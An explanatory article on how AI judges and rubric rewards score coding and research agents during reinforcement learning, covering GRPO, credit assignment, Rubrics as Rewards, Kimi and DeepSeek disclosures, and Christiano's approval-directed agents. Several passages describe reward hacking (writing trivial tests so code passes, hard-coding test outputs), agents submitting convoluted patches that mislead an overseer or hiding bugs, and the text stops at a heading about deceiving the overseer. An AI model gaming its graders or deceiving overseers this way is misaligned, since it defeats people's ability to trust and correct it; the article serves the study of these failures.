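# AI judges and rubric-based rewards for the intermediate steps of coding and research agents

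## Background: how agents are trained by reinforcement

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and reading the results. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. In the simplest case, the score depends only on how an attempt ended. Developers also use a second language model, called an AI judge, to do some of the scoring, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. By 2026, many published methods used AI judges to score an agent's individual actions on the way to the result.

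### A coding agent at work

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that a calendar program rejects 29 February. The agent can read the program's source code and run commands. It searches the code for "February" and gets back a list of files. It opens one of them, changes a line, runs the program and stops.

A *step* is one such action, up to the next response from the environment (here, the computer that holds the code). The complete attempt, from the first action to the last, is a *trajectory* or *rollout*. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for picking the next action based on what has happened so far. A language model writes its actions in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the policy gives a probability for each possible next token, and training changes those probabilities.

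When the agent stops, the training software runs a set of tests on the repaired program. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, computed from the final result alone. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal, also bases its rewards on each task's tests.

The *return* of a step is the total reward that arrives from that step onward. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, write it as

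$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. In the calendar task every reward before the last is zero. With $\gamma = 1$, then, the search, the opened file and the edit all have the same return: 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

Training uses the *advantage*, which is how much better an action or trajectory did than some baseline. The return alone is not enough, because a model that gets a return of 1 may already solve the task nine times out of ten. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

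### Group relative policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method widely used for language models, gets its baseline from a second network that is trained to predict returns and is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and instead compares the model's attempts with one another.

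On the calendar bug it goes like this. The current policy makes four separate attempts at the same task, and because it picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. One attempt passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.25, and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.5. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the mean, divided by the spread:

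$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If three attempts had passed and one had failed, each success would get +0.5 and the failure −1.5. The rarer result gets the number that is larger in magnitude. GRPO gives each attempt's number to every token the policy wrote during that attempt, but not to text returned by the environment, since the policy did not write it.

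The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To limit these changes, clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set range around its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so comparing them provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, filters out such groups. Groups with mixed results can still mislead training. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) points out that the calculation assumes the reward measures success and the attempts ran under comparable conditions, neither of which is guaranteed in long repair tasks.

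DeepSeek used GRPO, with 16 attempts per question, to train *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model that made the method popular. It still used GRPO for the specialist models it merged into *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

### The credit assignment problem

Suppose that in the attempt that passed, the agent read a configuration file unrelated to dates twice before finding the faulty line. Those tokens get +1.5, the same as the tokens of the edit that fixed the bug, so the update makes this pointless detour more likely. Suppose also that one of the failed attempts went straight to the right function and correctly identified a mistake in the leap-year rule, but mistyped a variable name in the final edit. The search and the diagnosis get −0.5 along with the typo, so the update makes a sound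 diagnosis less likely.

Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is the *credit assignment problem*. According to Huo and colleagues, training reinforces redundant actions in successful trajectories and suppresses useful actions in failed ones. The problem also affects research agents. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that when an agent finds good sources but writes them up badly, the report's low score also counts against the useful searches. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long stretch of work yields a single number, which is then applied to every token, including those that led nowhere.

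The method still works because the errors average out over many attempts. A step that makes no difference is about as common in failures as in successes, so the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it roughly cancel. A step that helps is more common in successes, so it is reinforced overall. But the longer the task, the more attempts it takes for the noise to cancel.

Agent trajectories are far longer than the answers in *DeepSeekMath*, which were capped at 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 steps and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens. All the tokens in a trajectory share one advantage, so a single wrong tool call at the third step can lead to the same penalty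 for dozens of correct actions after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, says credit assignment and the supervision of intermediate steps have become the field's central technical problem because a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier for each step as tasks get longer.

### Step rewards

The natural remedy is a *step reward* (also called a process reward), which is given for an intermediate step, either in addition to the outcome reward or in place of it. If finding the right function is rewarded and rereading the configuration file is not, the policy can learn the difference from far fewer attempts.

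*DeepSeekMath* already contained a version of GRPO with step rewards. A reward model scores every step of every answer in the group, and the algorithm normalizes those scores using their mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps. A mediocre step that leads to highly rated ones can therefore get a larger advantage than a good step that doesn't. A developer could instead credit each step with only its own reward, which can train quite different behaviour even though both designs use "step rewards".

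One source of step-level signals is the environment's replies, which Huo and colleagues use. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, "Nothing happens" marks a wasted action and "You pick up ..." marks progress, and the method scales each step's return down or up to match. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 95.3% of the chores after this training, against 77.9% for plain GRPO in earlier work. Much of that gap does not come from using the replies, because methods that only divided the final reward more finely among the steps had already reached 91 to 93%.

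Software can check a finished answer against the correct one, but a partial solution has no reference answer to compare it with. Karpathy gave this as the reason that rewards for intermediate steps had been slow to succeed. An AI judge can at least read a partial solution and score it.

### Reward hacking

Training optimizes a reward, which is only a proxy for what the designers want. A model can therefore earn a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject, which is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in R1's reasoning training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale runs.

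*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the inputs of the known tests and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The second kind can be much harder to detect. An early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and each step may look innocuous on its own, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a replication of part of that work, notes.

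Whether a reward hack counts as single-step or multi-step depends on where a step ends. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. An agent that plants a weakness and exploits it in one uninterrupted output has therefore hacked in a single step, but the same hack takes two steps if a reward or such a response arrives in between.

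One of their experiments has this two-step form. An agent receives a programming problem and first writes tests for it, which an AI judge scores. The agent then writes the program and receives a second reward based on how many of its own tests the program passes. The judge checks whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests together cover the problem. The agent can therefore cheat by writing correct tests so simple that even a bad program passes them.

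A simplified version, with invented numbers and a judge that slightly prefers thorough tests, makes the conflict easy to see:

| Tests the agent writes | Judge's score for the tests | Share of the tests that the later code passes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.5 on average |
| Trivial | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The judge ranks the two options correctly. Whether the agent learns to write thorough tests depends on whether the last column counts towards the choice of tests.

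In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer (the person or system that supplies the approval) would rate highest after consideration. Training an agent on an AI judge's approval of each step may recover that design, or it may only add a denser signal to training that still optimizes outcomes. Which of these a system does depends on what information the judge is given when it scores a step, and on whether the step also gets credit for anything that happens afterwards.

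## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a reward

Software could compute the reward for the calendar program because the program came with tests. Tasks like answering a medical question or writing a research report have no such tests, so developers use a language model to produce the reward instead. In the simplest setup, that model reads a finished answer and returns one score, which GRPO uses as it would a test result.

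### Kinds of judge

The *scalar reward model* is the oldest kind. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Training usually assumes that the chance of people preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

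A gap of 2 between two scores corresponds to about an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The model outputs only a score, without reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, says such models also need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

A *prompted judge* needs no training. The developer gives an ordinary chat model the question and the answer, asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This is easy to set up, but the reward depends heavily on how the model uses the scale, such as which answers it gives a 7.

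A *generative reward model* writes out an assessment before it gives a score, and developers usually train it for this purpose. Writing first lets it work through the problem, much as a reasoning model does before answering. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained generative verifiers, which check a solution in writing and then answer whether it is correct. The probability the model assigns to "Yes" is the score. In 2025, DeepSeek published a generative reward model that first writes principles suited to the question and then critiques the answers against them, which is close to writing its own rubric. Later that year, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) still listed supplying rewards for reinforcement learning as a newer use of such models than comparing answers or finding small mistakes in them.

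Developers can train a judge by reinforcement learning too. The judge in *SWE-Critix* (2026) assesses a coding agent's trajectory, reasons in writing, and ends with YES or NO. It gets +1 if its verdict agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. 91.3% of the training data has only test results, and the rest includes worked examples of the reasoning. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the judge learns to predict the test results by any method that works, and its explanation could be poor even when its verdict is right. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this by using human-written critiques to train a judge's assessments as well as its verdicts. The method improved results on seven reward-model benchmarks with both base models tested.

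A *rubric-guided judge* receives a list of criteria along with the answer. The term describes the judge's input, so it can apply to a prompted judge, a generative reward model, or a judge that writes no text at all. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that generates a yes or no for each criterion with a linear classifier that is attached to a frozen language model and outputs the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Either judge's outputs are combined using the same weighted sum.

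### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions whose answers software cannot check by matching them against a key. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field, most with a reference answer. They gave each question and its reference answer to a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) and instructed it to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each checkable without outside knowledge. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so most were near the low end of that range.

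Each criterion belongs to one of four categories. In the version with explicit weights, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and a pitfall, which names a mistake to avoid, 0.9. The judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

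Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the tests pass, the formula reduces to the ordinary outcome reward.

#### A worked score

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidosis that fast is risky, and the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

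Answers A and B are invented examples. Answer A does the calculation carefully, notes that the case is severe and calls for caution, and then recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why the first dose is only partial, and warns against overcorrection, but it shows no calculation and ignores the patient's data.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
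| Applies the formula for the total dose | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, before noting the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

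The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A gets 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 and answer B gets 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, so the answer that could hurt the patient scores higher. The result depends on the fourth criterion, which requires both showing the calculation and then noting the lower dose. A does only the first. A stricter judge would fail A on this criterion, which would lower its score to 0.38, and B would win.

GRPO can turn a near-tie like this into a large difference in advantage. In a group of just these two answers, dividing by the spread gives A an advantage of +0.71 and B −0.71, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. In a larger group the other answers also affect the spread, so the distortion is usually milder. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so the two advantages would be about +0.01 and −0.01.

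The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the answer invalid, but in the example "essential" is only a large weight. Because the reward is a weighted average, enough good marks elsewhere will make up for missing an essential criterion. Some later designs aggregate scores in tiers so that minor merits cannot offset a critical failure.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge receives the whole list of criteria with their category labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but nobody can recompute the rating from its parts or see which criterion caused a low rating.

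#### Training and results

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. For each question, it wrote 16 answers, gpt-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. Training ran for 300 steps.

The main baseline is a gpt-4o-mini judge that rates answers without a rubric. Compared with it, implicit aggregation raised the score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

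The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because gpt-4o-mini also graded the test. Part of the gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is cleaner evidence because its multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, and the gain there is much smaller.

A second experiment separates the ingredients. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

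| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

All three rubric rows use implicit aggregation. Compared with the plain rating, showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points, a rubric written without the reference adds 8.1, and a rubric built from the reference adds 12.0. The gains from the reference and the rubric therefore overlap, and much of a rubric's benefit comes from putting the content of the reference answer in a form that a judge can check.

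Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric variant significantly beats rating against a reference, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points. In what appears to be the same set-up, rubrics written by o3-mini from reference answers scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. It therefore seems unwise to read much into gaps of about a point, including the one between model-written and human-written rubrics.

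Using a stronger model to write the rubrics did not fully make up for the lack of a reference answer. Without one, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's to 31.9%. Having many criteria seems to help more than weighting them. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%.

Dropping the pitfalls did not change the result (37.2% both times). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to foresee which mistakes another model will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. Gunjal and colleagues describe them as phrased positively, so that meeting one earns credit, but their instructions to the rubric writer ask for pitfalls beginning "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A judge that took "Does not mention the risks" literally would reward an answer for leaving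 the risks out.

Rubrics raised the trained policy's score most when the judge was weakest. The score rose from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with gpt-4o-mini. The benefit did not shrink steadily as judges got stronger, though, since rubrics added only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

Other groups have since built on the method. On the same medical and scientific data, *CriPO* (2026) reports that GRPO with rubric rewards improved two small Qwen3 models by roughly 4 to 5 points on average, and that its own refinement added about 3 more. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, keeps the weighted average but has the judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric makes up half of the total reward, and format, citations and search make up the rest. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), however, rubric training lowered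 a small model's score for appropriate answers on part of HealthBench from 54.1 to 26.0.

Gunjal and colleagues call rubric scores "denser rewards", in the sense that an answer can earn partial credit. But seven verdicts are still combined into one number for the whole answer, so a rubric alone doesn't show which steps were good.

### What developers disclose about their own models

Chinese developers of open models have published fairly direct accounts of their judges, though the accounts differ in how much detail they give about what the judge reads.

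#### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several judges. For tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics and software repair, Moonshot used answer keys and tests. For creative writing and open questions, it used a *self-critique rubric reward*, in which K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics aim to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of prompt. Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, wrote that reward hacking, which the prescriptive rubrics aim to prevent, had spoiled most attempts to have language models judge qualitative work. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but K2 may otherwise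 weigh them against its own priors, so the aggregation is implicit.

One simple way to turn a ranking into numerical rewards is to give each response the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four responses and a clear order, the scores are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Pairwise judging of this kind always produces a winner, so even when all four responses are poor, the policy gets a training signal and the best one gets a positive advantage.

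The self-critique reward applies to a complete response. Two other K2 judges come closer to judging intermediate steps. One is a trained model that checks individual sentences for factual claims that the context does not support, including in tasks with many tool calls. Moonshot used it as a reward model to improve overall faithfulness, but does not specify in its description whether each sentence got its own reward.

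The other judge reads whole trajectories of simulated tool use. Each task has a rubric covering the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool calls and checkpoints along the way, so the judge considers how the agent worked. Moonshot used this judge's verdicts to filter training data, not as rewards. Before reinforcement learning began, it kept only the trajectories that met the criteria and trained K2 to imitate them.

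#### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. In both cases, each response received a single score.

Most of V3.2's search tasks had answers that DeepSeek could verify, but it also added some ordinary user-style requests for which searching helps. A generative reward model scored the responses to these requests against rubrics covering several aspects of quality. The coding agents trained on real software issues with tests. Language models helped select those issues, a much weaker role than scoring the agents' work.

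For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a rubric-guided generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek says this judge evaluates "policy trajectories", which could mean that it reads every search and tool result, or only that it scores whatever the policy produced. DeepSeek's description of the judge does not make clear which is meant, or whether a trajectory gets one score or several, so V4 is not evidence that the judge scores individual steps.

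The judge also affects the released V4 only indirectly. It scored the specialist models, which DeepSeek then merged by training a single model to match their token probabilities on text that the single model had written. This last stage gives a signal at every token, but the signal measures agreement with a specialist, and no judge evaluates individual actions.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) describes no judge or reward model in training, and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions only reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. Two outside readers of the full report add some detail. In *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, Rots (2026) lists "an agentic generative reward model" among the parts of the training he rebuilt. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer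 explains that the system can copy the agent's finished sandbox, the isolated virtual machine where it worked, so that judging doesn't change the original.

Together, these accounts suggest that the judge can run its own commands. It could then start the program the agent wrote, whereas a judge limited to text would have to rely on the agent's claim that the program works. Moonshot evidently expected cheating, since a web development task earns no reward if the project fails to build or the agent fakes the result. The sandbox is copied after the agent finishes, which suggests that the judge scores the end state and that the steps count only through their effect on it.

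#### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also described using AI judges in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), a model chooses the better of two answers according to a written principle. Those choices then train a model that gives each answer a single score, which serves as the reward. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment (December 2024), a judge with access to the company's safety policies scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought from the judge so that training does not directly reward reasoning for looking good. Both methods score complete answers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions both verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models.

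OpenAI deliberately gave its judge less to read. A judge that reads the policy's reasoning can catch more mistakes, but training can then reward the policy for writing reasoning that the judge scores highly.

### When the model judges itself

DeepSeek-V4 uses the same network to write answers and to score them as a generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains both skills together. K2 also judges its own responses. A shared network lets the judge improve with the policy, whereas a small fixed judge would soon be unable to understand the work of a policy that keeps improving. DeepSeek reports that sharing the network makes scoring robust and that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

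A model that judges its own answers can make the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose it has wrongly learned that the acidosis patient should get the full 780 mEq at once. In four attempts, it recommends 780 mEq three times and, by luck, the safe dose of 150 mEq once. Acting as judge, it gives each 780 mEq answer 0.9 and the 150 mEq answer 0.4. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +0.5 to each wrong answer and −1.5 to the right one, so the update makes the model more likely to repeat its error and less likely to recommend the safe dose.

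A separate judge may well make the same mistake, since language models learn from much the same text. A network that both answers and judges can catch the mistake if its rubric includes "about 150 mEq", because that figure came from the reference answer, not from the network. An overseer's independence may therefore depend more on where the standard comes from than on which model applies it. By this measure, the least independent arrangement is a model that writes its own answers, invents its own criteria and grades itself.

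When the judge and the model being trained share a network, comparing responses within a group largely removes the incentive for the model to learn to give itself high marks. If the judge adds 0.2 to every score, the group's mean also rises by 0.2 and no advantage changes. In K2's pairwise comparisons, one response has to lose however lenient the critic is towards both. Group comparison does not remove a bias towards one kind of answer over another, such as answers with the phrasing or arguments that the network itself tends to produce.

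Training the judge alongside the policy also makes progress harder to measure, because a rising average score could come from better answers or from a change in what the judge rewards. Developers need an independent measure to tell which it is. If the judge is fixed, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a rising average score means that the policy's answers have changed.

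Moonshot's remedy was to keep updating K2's critic during reinforcement learning, using fresh attempts at tasks with checkable results. It argues that this also grounds the critic's more subjective judgments. That is plausible for mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. It is less clear why practice at recognizing a correct proof should improve a critic's judgment of a short story, where there is no answer key to show that its judgment has drifted. The updates also change what the critic's approval means, because a critic that learns from which attempts succeeded will tend to approve of whatever looks likely to succeed.

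## Approval-directed agents

Most of the judges described so far score finished answers for use in training. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, instead proposed using approval to choose each action. He offered this design as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected results.

### Arthur and Hugh

The proposal has two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an AI agent. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

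$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[H(a)\right]$$

Here $H(a)$ is Hugh's rating of action $a$, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. Unlike the return in reinforcement learning, this formula has no sum over later steps. In the earlier example of an agent that writes its own tests, Arthur would write the thorough tests because Hugh rates them slightly higher. The comparison does not include how many tests the later program passes.

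Arthur's choices can still take account of the future. Christiano says Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. A rating based on expected rather than observed consequences is *foresight approval*. Hugh's foresight affects Arthur only through the rating of the present action.

Arthur acts on the rating Hugh *would* give, so in practice Hugh does not have to rate anything and can oversee many agents at once without being present. The imagined Hugh can take far longer over each decision than a real supervisor could, and he can judge very small decisions. In chess, he might rate the program's choice of which lines of play to examine next, instead of its final move. Christiano also allows him powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight.

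How Arthur gets its estimates depends on the available technology. Christiano described an easy case in which a system can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate action $a$ from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every available action and takes the one with the highest estimated rating. Developers now put nearly the same question to a prompted judge, although they usually ask how good the action is, not what a particular person would conclude after hours of thought.

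In a harder case, Arthur must learn from examples. Hugh occasionally enters ratings, and he can rate any action at any moment, including past moments and actions Arthur did not take. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it for high-stakes work. Arthur would be predicting whatever rating someone eventually enters, so an intruder who gained access to the ratings could influence Arthur's actions, perhaps even before entering anything. A reward model trained on human comparisons is closer to this case than to the easy one.

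### Claimed advantages

Arthur takes an approval-directed action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good each decision can be. Christiano openly accepts this limit. An optimal chess program plays good moves whether or not Hugh can see why they are good, while Arthur plays only moves that Hugh would approve. But the limit applies to each decision separately. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

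In return, Christiano expects the design to *fail gracefully*. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and only glances at each action. Arthur then does sloppy work, somebody notices, and Hugh fixes the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designers would correct the goal if they noticed. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh approves of concealment. The argument is more convincing for a lazy overseer than for a gullible one. A gullible reviewer might rate a patch that hides a bug above one that openly leaves it unfixed, and Arthur would then hide the bug.

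The design also requires its builders to decide little in advance. The builders of a goal-directed agent have to choose a goal, and may also lock in a decision theory, a set of prior beliefs or an attitude to infinity without noticing. The agent might never correct a mistake in these on its own. In an unforeseen situation, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of. If Hugh approves, Arthur can even change its own reasoning process or its overseer.

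Finally, judging a weak agent's next action is much easier than judging outcomes, which would in principle require evaluating the entire future of the universe. Christiano therefore suggests starting with simple agents and simple overseers and scaling up both. Arthur can advise Hugh while he rates, help define a better overseer, or oversee its own more powerful successor. The scaling works only if each overseer approves of the move to a stronger one and can recognize which changes are improvements.

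Using an AI judge is consistent with Christiano's 2014 proposal. In that proposal, however, an AI becomes the overseer because the previous overseer approved of it. A developer who picks a judge because it is cheap to run skips that approval.

Christiano asked whether the agent would be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether examples alone could define approval. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought the most important question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. He also worried that a person who thought for a very long time, or who realized they were in a thought experiment, might come to care about different things, so he preferred to ask what the overseer, Hugh, would say after a few hours at his desk.

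### Rating a risky action

An overseer who knows more than the agent can also mislead it. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that his overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Arthur then drives, because driving has a 99% chance of being the best action and a fatal mistake scores 0, the same as a needless detour.

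Christiano offers two remedies and thinks that Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can give the high rating to whatever was best given what Arthur knew, so that driving gets a low rating even if Hugh knows the bridge is sound. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be, with a small penalty for excessive caution and a very large one for a collapse. The numbers in the last row are invented:

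| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for the action that is best given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 |
| By result: safe crossing 1, staying 0.995, collapse 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Both remedies are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. A judge that scores coding steps benefits from the same kind of information. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without looking inside, and the folder held only temporary files. If the judge sees only the command and its harmless result, it has little reason to mark the step down. It can tell that the agent took a risk if it also sees that the agent never listed the folder's contents.

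The remedies differ in how they treat hindsight. Hugh does not need to know how things turned out to say what was best given Arthur's knowledge, but if he rates by results, knowing the results makes his ratings more accurate. Taken to the extreme, this undoes the proposal. If Hugh rated every action by its actual results, Arthur's estimate of the rating would just be its own estimate of how well the action would turn out. Arthur would then choose as a goal-directed agent with Hugh's goals would, and Hugh's limited understanding would no longer restrain it. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo later raised a related objection to training agents on approval.)

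### Maximizing approval and following it

Even a careful overseer like Hugh makes mistakes. Suppose a coding agent could submit a patch so convoluted that he would misread it and rate it 0.95, while the best honest patch would get 0.8. An agent that takes the action with the highest expected rating submits the convoluted patch. The better it predicts Hugh's ratings, the more patches of this kind it can find.

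Christiano proposes applying the same procedure to the agent's internal decisions. Before Arthur can choose a patch, it has to decide what to calculate and where to look. If it makes those decisions because they help it predict or obtain high ratings, it still has an internal goal. It could instead make each decision because Hugh would rate that decision highly. Hugh would not approve of a search for patches that he would misread, so Arthur would not begin one. In Christiano's phrase, the convoluted patch would not bring "approval for approved reasons".

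This protection is incomplete. An internally approval-directed agent might still come upon the convoluted patch during an honest search, and Hugh would still misread it. But the agent would not be trying to find his mistakes. That matters a great deal, because an error that affects one ordinary patch in a thousand could affect most of the patches that an agent selects for their high ratings.

An approval-directed agent cannot choose every operation by working out whether Hugh would approve of it, because working that out takes operations too. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs have the same problem. A program copies a number from one register to another because that is its next instruction, whatever the program is for. An approval-directed agent can likewise use simple routines that someone chose because they lead to approved behaviour.

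It is much less clear how to train such an agent. A judge that scores each search and edit is scoring the agent's actions, not the decisions behind them. Scoring the model's written reasoning would come closer to scoring those decisions, but it carries the risk that led OpenAI to hide that reasoning from its judge.

In 2014 Christiano doubted that developers could get approval-directed agents from a black-box search, which tries out candidate agents and selects them by their behaviour. Such a search gives no control over how an agent works inside. An agent that maximizes reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as humans were selected for reproductive fitness but don't reliably maximize it. Christiano later changed his mind and thought that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, could probably produce approval-directed agents. In one later version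 of his proposal, a learning agent proposes actions and usually carries them out. With a small probability, the overseer scores the proposed action instead, and the agent is trained on that score.

### A plan to deceive the overseer

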